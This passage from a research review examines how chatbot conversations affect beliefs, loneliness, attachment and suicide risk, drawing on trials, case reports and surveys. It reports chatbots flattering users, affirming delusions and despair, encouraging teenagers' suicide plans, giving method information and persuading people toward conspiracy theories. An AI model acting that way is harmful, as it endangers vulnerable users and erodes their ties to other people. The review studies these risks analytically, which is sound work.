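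In the other trial, the chatbots had access to each person's main objection but still had no advantage over a leaflet. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents to a government leaflet, one of two chatbots, or nothing. The leaflet did at least as well as either chatbot. After 45 days it still had a modest effect on parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, while the chatbots had none. The more conversational chatbot had the smallest effect, but it also wrote less than half as much as the other, so the lack of information may have mattered more than the style. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, which makes the comparison less reliable.

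### Conspiracy beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short dialogues with GPT-4 made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. The effects were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, and lasted at least two months. A follow-up by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, suggests that the content of the dialogues produced most of the effect, although many readers had credited the conversation itself.

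In an experiment, 903 people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a dialogue with a model that argued against the theory, others read a single message from the model, and a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. Compared with the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

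The unrelated chat was as contingent as the dialogue, so being answered was clearly not enough to change a belief. But the single message was contingent too, because the model wrote it in response to the participant's own theory and reasons. The experiment therefore compares one answer with several, and has no equivalent of the magazine article in the earlier example. A general article about the moon landings might change beliefs much less than either, since Costello and colleagues note that ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories tend to have modest effects.

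An experiment with 1,290 people changed the dialogue one feature at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the model was instructed to inform people and not persuade them, it put much less effort into building rapport, yet belief fell by 11.6 points. Neither presenting the exchange as a debate nor halving the length of the replies made a clear difference. Only the version that had to argue without evidence or reasoning did much worse. It used stories and appeals to empathy instead, and lowered belief by 3.8 points. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of more than half the standard effect, so rapport may still contribute modestly. Even so, feeling understood seems to matter much less here than it did for loneliness. This agrees with the sycophancy experiments in which a warm tone did not change how far people's judgments moved.

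The table lists the trials that reported separate effects for fixed text and conversation. All effects are measured against a control group. Points are on a 100-point scale, and SD means standard deviations.

| What the trial tried to change | Fixed text | Conversation | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion, GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points | Length and probably the number of facts |
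| Political opinion, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | Length and probably the number of facts |
| Conspiracy belief | 10.3 points | 13.1 points | Number of chances to present evidence |
| Intention to take a stool test | 0.60 SD | 0.64 SD | Three more minutes with the chatbot |
| Intention to vaccinate a child | 0.53 SD | 0.48 or 0.33 SD | Who wrote the text, and personalization |

Conversation can also move people toward false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared dialogues that argued for a conspiracy theory with dialogues that argued against one, and the average effects did not differ significantly. But belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against and 7% of those who heard the case for, while the misleading dialogues more often produced a small increase in belief. Both conditions were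 dialogues, so the comparison doesn't show whether a misleading article would have done as much.

### Trials with people in distress

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that helps people reinterpret the end of a relationship. Among 254 adults who had been through a breakup, distress a week later had fallen by 0.70 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the control group. That is a large effect for one conversation. But the control group only filled in surveys, so the study can't separate the effect of interactivity, in any of its four meanings, from the effect of the advice. A worksheet with the same exercise might have helped as much.

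Some trials compare therapy chatbots with reading material. An early one, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, compared students who used a chatbot called Woebot with a group given only information, and found that the Woebot users became less depressed over two weeks. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled later trials and found that chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.53 standard deviations more than books did in five studies, and by 0.19 more than a waiting list did in three.

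The difference of 0.53 standard deviations can't be read as the effect of being answered. Unless the books made people worse, a chatbot's advantage over a book should be smaller than its advantage over no help at all, but here it was larger. The two sets of studies must therefore have differed in some other way, such as how good the chatbots were or how unwell the participants were.

*Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* used a design that could separate the effect of conversation from that of therapeutic content. One group used a therapy chatbot. A second read an e-book about depression and a daily article on the same theme as that day's therapy session. A third discussed the same daily theme with Xiaoai, a Chinese chatbot made for small talk. If the benefit came from conversation, both chatbots should help more than the reading. If it came from therapeutic content,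 the therapy chatbot and the reading should both help more than the small talk. The design can't separate contingency from responsiveness, because a chatbot made for small talk may also be friendly.

Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, varied responsiveness more directly. They divided 60 Afghan women among ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, and a waiting list. Women who used the supportive version rated its empathy higher. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), which describes the same three-group design, says the supportive instructions, and not just the model, played a critical role in the women's improvement. The trial is too small to show how large that role was. Its results are consistent with the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which the caring companion reduced loneliness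 much more than the unemotional assistant did.

None of these trials isolates the effect of choosing what to ask. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from a four-week trial, examines whether people chose an AI or a human for support, and someone can choose a chatbot without having much control over the conversation. Choice may nevertheless be the most dangerous of the four for a suicidal user, though the danger still comes from the content. A journalist can leave a detail out of an article, usually without the reader ever knowing, but a chatbot user can ask for it, so the developer has to decide in advance how the model should answer.

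### What carries over to a suicidal user

The effect of being answered depends on the outcome. For opinions and intentions, the gain from conversation ranges from nothing to about half, and some of it probably comes from extra information. These results fit the media position fairly well. But a responsive chatbot reduced loneliness about four times as much as an unemotional one that also answered every message, at least for the next few minutes. The media position doesn't explain that result well unless a caring tone counts as content.

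A person who thinks they are a burden has both a belief and a feeling. To challenge the belief with specific evidence, a model needs the person's answers, because it has almost no information about their family. It already has a great deal of evidence about the moon landings. The conspiracy experiments might suggest that evidence can change a belief and that one good message is nearly enough, but contingency could matter more for this belief than for a conspiracy theory. It could also matter less, if someone in a crisis is too exhausted to follow an argument. We can't determine which from the persuasion trials.

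Most of the participants were healthy volunteers on survey websites, and researchers chose the topic or at least the task. Participants usually rated their feelings or intentions a few minutes later. None of the effects described here is on suicidal ideation. An average from healthy adults could also hide a benefit or harm to more vulnerable people, as the overall average did in the trials of recovery stories.

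An ethical trial with suicidal people could compare two forms of help, such as a supportive chatbot and a web page with the same advice, with clinicians monitoring both groups. It would measure the benefit of good answers, but we would learn little from it about bad ones, such as a reply that dismisses what someone has just confided. Being answered may make the most difference in those cases. Changing the instructions to the same model was enough to turn a clear fall in loneliness into no change, even without any contempt or encouragement of harm. So being answered may widen the range of possible outcomes more than it shifts the average, and most of these trials were designed to measure the average.

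## Whether effects build up with repeated use

If a chatbot's influence is more like a relationship, the reply in the earlier example should have more influence after weeks of daily conversation than in response to a first message. Media research offers little evidence on this because its main studies counted deaths in the weeks after a single event. Testing the idea requires trials that follow chatbot users over time, preferably with each person randomly assigned to a chatbot.

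In one of the largest trials of this kind, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how warm a chatbot was and tracked how people responded over a month (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

### Setting a model's warmth

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies to adjust their vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.

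The researchers could then set the model's warmth by multiplying the vector by a number from -1 to +1. At 0, the model (Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and modify) behaved as usual. At +1, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed personal interest in the user. At -1, it was formal and distant. They used the vector instead of a written instruction, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When they simulated users who asked for a different manner, the steered model barely changed, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

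The vector also changed the model's sycophancy, which rose from 37% to 89% on a standard test between settings slightly more extreme than those in the trial. People who used a warm model therefore probably got more agreement too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person one of five warmth settings, emotional or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the team did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence than comparisons between settings.

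### What grew and what faded

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on 100-point scales.

| Rating | Average gap, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.40 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.22 | Little change |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.04 | Rose with all models, faster with warm ones |
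| Feeling understood | 10.34 | Fell with all models, faster with warm ones |
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | 14.48 | Settled within the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 | Measured only at the start and end |

The gaps are averages, so they don't show how much anything grew. The sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about two points a week in all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. If the published trends apply evenly across the settings, the gap between warm and cold models was already about 5 points after the first week and reached about 7 after the fourth, so most of it had appeared within five conversations. The overall rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may be due more to the approaching end than to a steadily deepening bond.

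With repeated use, people felt less understood by the model but became sadder about parting from it. Excitement also fades in good human relationships, as Kirk and colleagues point out, but in those relationships the deepening attachment brings benefits.

The best evidence that repetition matters comes from people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of conversations with a warm model raised it by 5.83 points compared with a cold one, whereas the warmth of a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. But the people who talked to the model for a month answered just after their last conversation, while those who had a single conversation had not talked to it for a month, so some of the difference may come from how recent the experience was.

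A test at the end of the sessions avoids that problem. Participants could finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model before it shut down. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. On average, though, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a cold model as to a warm one, so some of this may be politeness.

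Attachment peaked at a warmth of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model had a warmth of about +0.28. That is between the tested settings of 0 and +0.5, so ordinary assistants may not be far from the level that produced the most attachment.

The memory feature barely changed how much participants liked the model or how attached they became. They did notice the feature, rating the model's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without.

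Warmth did not measurably improve psychosocial health either. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Warm models raised people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this effect shrank over the month. People who talked about their own emotional concerns ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics. Kirk and colleagues think it more likely that the first group missed a benefit than that the conversations harmed them directly, because their emotional health ended up about the same as the single-session group's.

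### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes without much enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting by separation distress.

The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their wanting it rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, a pattern the researchers call dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. The difference was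 larger between warm models on emotional topics and cold models on political ones, at one additional person for every 11.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The method counted only the direction of each trend, so even a tiny rise in sadness counted, and sadness tended to rise for everyone as the study ended. People can also be sad that something is over, such as a vacation, without craving more of it.

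The difference between early and later ratings matters for training because developers typically use ratings of single exchanges. In the first session, warm models had an 11-point advantage in ratings, almost three times their advantage after 20 sessions, although they were no more helpful at any stage. Training on first impressions therefore favors more warmth than people's later ratings would justify.

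Waiting a month to collect the ratings would weaken this pressure but not remove it, because people still found the warm models more engaging at the end. Rewarding a model when users come back could make things worse, since people may return because they want to talk to it, not because they like it or benefit from it.

### Trials with other comparisons

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. After four weeks, none of these conditions had a detectable effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An engaging voice differs from a warm model,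 but the result is a reason not to assume that every friendly feature creates attachment.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because the trial assigned the type of conversation but let people decide how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonelier may well talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes that all the participants shared over the four weeks can't be attributed to ChatGPT.

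In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot group had continued using Replika, while 62% of the word-game group had continued playing the games.

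*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this result as complicating the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. The result also makes continued use a poor sign of a relationship, since people can keep doing crosswords without having a relationship with them. But the researchers assigned people to Replika, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

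Repeated use alone does not guarantee attachment. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. Over time, participants found the chatbot less appealing and confided in it less.

In a more recent trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic or neutral version felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. This is hard to reconcile with the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which that feeling declined. The models, topics and questions all differed, and neither trial can show which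 difference mattered.

The sycophantic group also became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. That shift appeared early and then held. In the British trial, the view of the model as a friend followed a similar pattern.

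Participants did not grow more certain of their own views over the three weeks. We might expect them to if the feedback position is right, but Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot after every conversation and let people pick from a list of topics, so a belief had little chance to carry over from one session to the next.

### After months of use

The effects that worry people most may take longer than a few weeks to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to do so later, and also to confide in it more and use it more for companionship. For most users, the bond seems to have persisted more than it grew. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the share who described theirs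 as a supportive companion rose from 40% to 42%.

Users who stayed more engaged had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that association. The associations were small, and the second survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so someone whose life was going badly might have withdrawn from friends first and turned to Character.AI afterward. Almost two-thirds of the original sample did not take the second survey, and people who were happier or used the chatbot more were less likely to return.

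Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact with people. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the study, when people could use AI again. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to socialize.

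Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not as a companion, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet doesn't ask a colleague, and over time many small exchanges with other people may disappear. The benefit of stopping was larger for people with older accounts, though not for those who used ChatGPT for longer each day. Early adopters may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits an effect that builds up over months without any bond. None of the three positions predicts this very well, because the harm comes from what the user no longer does, rather than from what the replies contain or how the user feels about the chatbot. For someone who already feels like a burden, small requests for help may make up much of their remaining contact with other people.

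### A relationship, a habit or a long-running series

Attachment would grow with repetition in a relationship, but so do habits and affection for the characters in a series. Participants in the British trial rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and someone who has watched a series every evening for a month may well feel much the same after the last episode. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because the warm and cold groups followed the same schedule and the warm group became more attached. That attachment could still be like a viewer's attachment to a series, though, since viewers also prefer a lovable character to a dull one.

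A close friend knows you. If being known were important to the bond with a chatbot, people whose model remembered them should have become clearly more attached, but they did not. Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues even felt increasingly understood by a system that forgot them between conversations. The user remembers the earlier conversations in either case, just as a viewer remembers earlier episodes. The bond therefore seems to develop mostly on the user's side, which makes it look more parasocial than the objections to that word suggest. Still, these were short conversations over a few weeks, and a year of shared history might matter more. Warm models also gave people the impression of being remembered when they weren't, which could have hidden some of the effect of real memory.

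Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found evidence that these bonds also differ from friendship in that a chatbot is easier to replace than a friend usually is. They had 110 people who already used a companion chatbot talk once a week to a plain one with no name or personality. At first, participants saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. However, about a quarter of the participants had dropped out by the fourth week, and the study had no comparison group of people without a companion chatbot. A better test would swap someone's chatbot for an equally warm one halfway through a trial and see whether they missed the first.

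None of these trials tests the relationship position's main prediction, which is that the same reply has more influence after repeated use. They measure attachment, and a person can be attached to someone whose advice they ignore. Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the model each week to see whether it could persuade them, but they plan to publish those results separately.

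The study's measure of reliance is the closest evidence so far on whether effects build up. It covered wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on what it had said. People who talked about emotional topics relied on the model more than people who talked about politics, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points over the month. This is some evidence that influence builds up, although personal advice is also easier to act on than an argument about government policy.

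Attachment to a chatbot can help or harm a user. A person in crisis who trusts a chatbot may be more likely to call their sister when it suggests doing so, but also more likely to believe it when it agrees that nobody cares about them. The outcome depends on what the chatbot writes, and the trials measured neither effect.

These studies also provide little evidence about vulnerable users, whom most did not try to recruit. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 more vulnerable members of their chatbot group with the other 47 and found no difference in how much people thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. But the vulnerable group was small, and although its members were lonelier or had more mental health conditions than the others, they were not necessarily suicidal. The British trial's precise null result for emotional health could also hide harm to a few users. If a warm model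 had worsened the emotional health of one participant in a hundred by half a standard deviation, the average would have moved by 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin of error.

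## What reported cases and surveys show

Clinical trials of chatbots tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, as Varadarajan and colleagues point out, so evidence about the most vulnerable users comes mainly from news stories, clinical case reports and surveys. These sources describe three ways a chatbot might harm someone: by supplying dangerous information, by affirming a user's despair or delusion, or by taking the place of people who would otherwise have helped. Dangerous information fits the media position, because it would be just as dangerous in an article. Affirmation fits the feedback position, or the relationship position if the user believed the chatbot because they felt close to it. Taking the place of other people fits the relationship position best when someone confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, although any absorbing habit can keep people from their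 friends.

### Cases sorted by what the chatbot allegedly did

The clearest allegation that a chatbot supplied harmful information concerns a 17-year-old who died by suicide in June 2025. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) describes conversations in which a chatbot reportedly gave him information about a method. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of a similar failure, in which chatbots gave restrictive dieting advice to people who wanted help recovering from an eating disorder.

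In other reported cases, chatbots affirmed users' plans or beliefs. According to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), the parents of two teenagers who died by suicide told a Senate hearing that chatbots had encouraged their children's plans over prolonged interactions. A clinical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describes a patient whose chatbot went along with delusional beliefs. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not the main cause of the psychosis. News stories rarely include such a judgment from people who examined the patient.

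*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a possible case of displacement. A 19-year-old man had improved little after six weeks of treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. But he was already socially withdrawn when he entered treatment, so the chatbot may have filled evenings he would have spent alone anyway.

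Many cases could involve all three mechanisms. If a teenager confides in a chatbot for months, stops talking to their parents and then receives dangerous information, each position can explain part of what happened. Nobody can rerun the case without the information, or with a parent present, to find out which part mattered most.

Sorting cases also can't show how common each mechanism is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, for example, chose 18 reported cases, three for each of six outcomes, such as addiction, psychosis and suicide. They had a language model label what each chatbot did and what followed. They write that the chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to the harm, but a reported sequence of events can't demonstrate that.

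The same stories can also look like more evidence than they are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* tabulates cases by the chatbot's role, and its "Case 13" is the entire review of 36 press cases mentioned earlier. That review analyzed journalists' allegations without trying to verify them, but the table presents the same material as instances of chatbots validating maladaptive beliefs and reinforcing distorted thinking.

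### How a case becomes news

That press review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, helps explain why the known cases look as they do. It covers 71 English and French articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 45 with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Lawsuits give reporters a story, named parties and documents to quote, so a death is much more likely to make the news if the family found the chat logs and hired a lawyer than if nobody checked the person's phone.

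Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical records. Suicide was the outcome in 35. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This shows which stories about minors reach the press, so it isn't evidence that chatbots are more dangerous to them. The figures also count articles rather than cases, so a case covered by five articles counts five times.

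Long use seems to be the norm in these stories. In 23 of the 29 articles that gave a length of use, the person had used the chatbot for months. But another 32 articles gave no length, and those may include many shorter exchanges.

Articles about these deaths are themselves media exposure. WHO advises journalists to tell readers where to find help and not to blame a single cause, but only 18 of the 71 articles told readers where to find help, and only four mentioned explanations other than the chatbot. The review classed 29 of the headlines as alarmist. Quoting someone's last messages to a chatbot may be like quoting a suicide note, which WHO also advises against. A lonely reader who confides in a chatbot every night could easily identify with the person in the story. The review did not measure how the coverage affected readers, but the research on the Werther effect applies to these articles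 whether a chatbot's own influence is more like media exposure or a relationship.

### Reports from users and families

A larger collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that the group gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest.

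Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of them. The raters agreed only moderately on who was delusional, because the reports were short and often didn't say how firmly the person held the belief. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a death by suicide.

Social isolation appeared in 105 reports, more than any other outcome. This result depends heavily on who was writing, which weakens its apparent support for displacement. The published figures imply that about 84% of accounts by others described isolation, compared with about 31% of accounts by users. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves. A wife may also notice that her husband has withdrawn when he does not, or he may have withdrawn mainly from her. Companionship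 was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so some of these people were probably lonely beforehand.

The dates are more suggestive. Among the 86 reports that gave one, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on earlier chats. If the feedback position is right, harm should increase after such changes. But Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbot use was growing too. The form also opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered the previous few months best, and it closed before many later harms could have become known. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as a preliminary signal, not evidence of whether chatbots cause harm or how often.

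### Adults with recent mental health problems

Unlike these collections, the study by Varadarajan and colleagues was open to people who had not been harmed. The team began with 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used software to find 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely and turned the themes into survey questions. Their raters often disagreed about how to classify a passage, so the Reddit work is more useful for developing questions than for counting cases.

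The survey covered 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental health problem. About half had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. As reasons for turning to AI, 62% cited not wanting to burden or worry someone and 53% cited fear of judgment or misunderstanding. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. Since 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, many of the others had someone they could have told but chose not to. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

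These answers fit displacement, but the survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced a conversation with another person or the user would otherwise have told no one. AI was the only source of support for 16% of participants, and 70% of that group had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year.

People with and without past-year suicidal ideation reported similar benefits from AI, but those with ideation reported more problems. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

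| Reported experience | How much higher with past-year suicidal ideation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Harm-facilitating behavior by the AI | 0.57 (0.29 to 0.86) |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Harmful or destabilizing conversations | 0.42 (0.13 to 0.72) |
| Attachment to a particular AI or persona | 0.35 (0.08 to 0.64) |

"Harm-facilitating behavior" meant that the AI encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. At least one of these happened to 44% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The measure covers affirmation and displacement but not dangerous information, so it can't be used to rank the three mechanisms.

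Harmful replies may have made some people worse. But people in crisis are also more likely to raise subjects, such as self-harm, on which a chatbot can give a harmful reply. Low mood might also make people remember everything more negatively, but then we would expect them to report fewer benefits too, and they did not. Frequent users were no more likely than others to report harm-facilitating behavior by chatbots, so total exposure doesn't explain the pattern. People who reported more of it did rely on AI more, which fits the longer trials, where reliance and time spent seemed to be different things.

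Survey participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities in emotional support from AI, at 4.46 out of 5, and emotional warmth as the least important, at 3.99. Of the 15 AI behaviors in the survey, sycophancy had the strongest association with bad outcomes. However, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, so what people say they value may differ from what they return to.

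Participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three continued the conversation, and three gave crisis resources or connected the person with a human. Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the second group from that of the first to get a score from −3 (always continue) to +3 (always refer or hand over). The average was 1.30 among people without past-year suicidal ideation, 0.54 among those with it, and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. On average, the people at highest risk had almost no preference between the two kinds of reply. Across the whole sample, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. Participants were ranking what they thought they would want in a hypothetical crisis, which may not be what would keep them safe in a real one.

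### What teenagers report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harm from chatbots, from uncomfortable requests for personal information to encouragement of dangerous behavior. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.1% of respondents said they had experienced at least one. A chatbot had encouraged self-harm, according to 14.7%, and suicidal thoughts, according to 13.0%.

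Accounts of the survey differ on whether these are percentages of all the teenagers or only of those who had used a chatbot. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes the 47.1% who reported a harm as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but elsewhere says that nearly half of users reported one. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the figure as a share of users. About 60% of the sample had used a chatbot, so if the figure referred to all the teenagers, 78% of users would have experienced a harm, which is hard to believe when many had tried a chatbot only once or twice. The figure more likely refers to users, which would mean that 28% of all the teenagers had experienced a harm and about 9% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm.

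That would still be a large number of teenagers, but these accounts list the harms without giving the exact questions, and "encouraged" could cover very different experiences. A teenager might say yes because a chatbot told them to hurt themselves, because a character said something similar in a dark role-play, or because a clumsy reply made them feel worse. Since 85% of users gave entertainment as a reason for using chatbots, role-play may account for some of the answers.

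Thirteen-year-olds reported more of several harms than older teenagers, and heterosexual teenagers reported more of many harms than other teenagers. The researchers found the second pattern counterintuitive because earlier work had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risk online. The pattern may be real, but some teenagers give extreme answers as a joke, which inflates the reported rates of rare experiences the most. If 3% of respondents said yes to everything, they would account for almost a quarter of the 13.0%.

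Observing what young people type avoids some of these problems. Keystroke records in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* showed relatively few attempts to get support for psychological symptoms, whereas 49% of the users in Hinduja and Patchin's survey said they used chatbots for emotional or mental health support. Both can be right, since the survey would count someone who had asked for support only once, even if that request was a tiny share of what they typed. The keystroke study did not use a representative sample or measure what happened to anyone after a risky conversation. It suggests that young people may bring their distress into role-play instead of asking for help, which would make that distress harder to find in the records.

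### Reports of benefit

Many more people say that chatbots help them than harm them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 75% found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3% found them harmful that often. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed young people nationwide for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. AJMC (2026) reports that nearly one in five of those surveyed had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and that 91.7% of those who had done so found it helpful. AJMC adds that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users say.

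Some people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Varadarajan and colleagues included a category for Reddit posts in which someone had turned to AI as a last resort to avoid acting on suicidal thoughts. In their survey, 107 people said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important reason to use AI. Of these, 65 said it helped often or almost every time, and 42 said it helped less often. Among the eight goals in the survey, staying safe had the largest gap between how important it was to people and how often AI helped them achieve it.

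Even a mediocre chatbot may help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) attributes the appeal of chatbots in a crisis to their being accessible, anonymous and always available. At three in the morning, there may be nobody else to talk to. Among the 98 survey participants who answered a question about delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges, delay was most strongly associated with the chatbot helping them organize their thoughts. A worksheet can do some of that too, so the benefit doesn't necessarily come from feeling close to the chatbot.

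A chatbot may also be able to reverse some displacement. Participants whose chatbot suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of later contacting someone they trusted (95% interval 1.34 to 3.49). But people with close friends are more likely both to mention them, which gives the chatbot someone to suggest, and to call them without prompting. Suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional.

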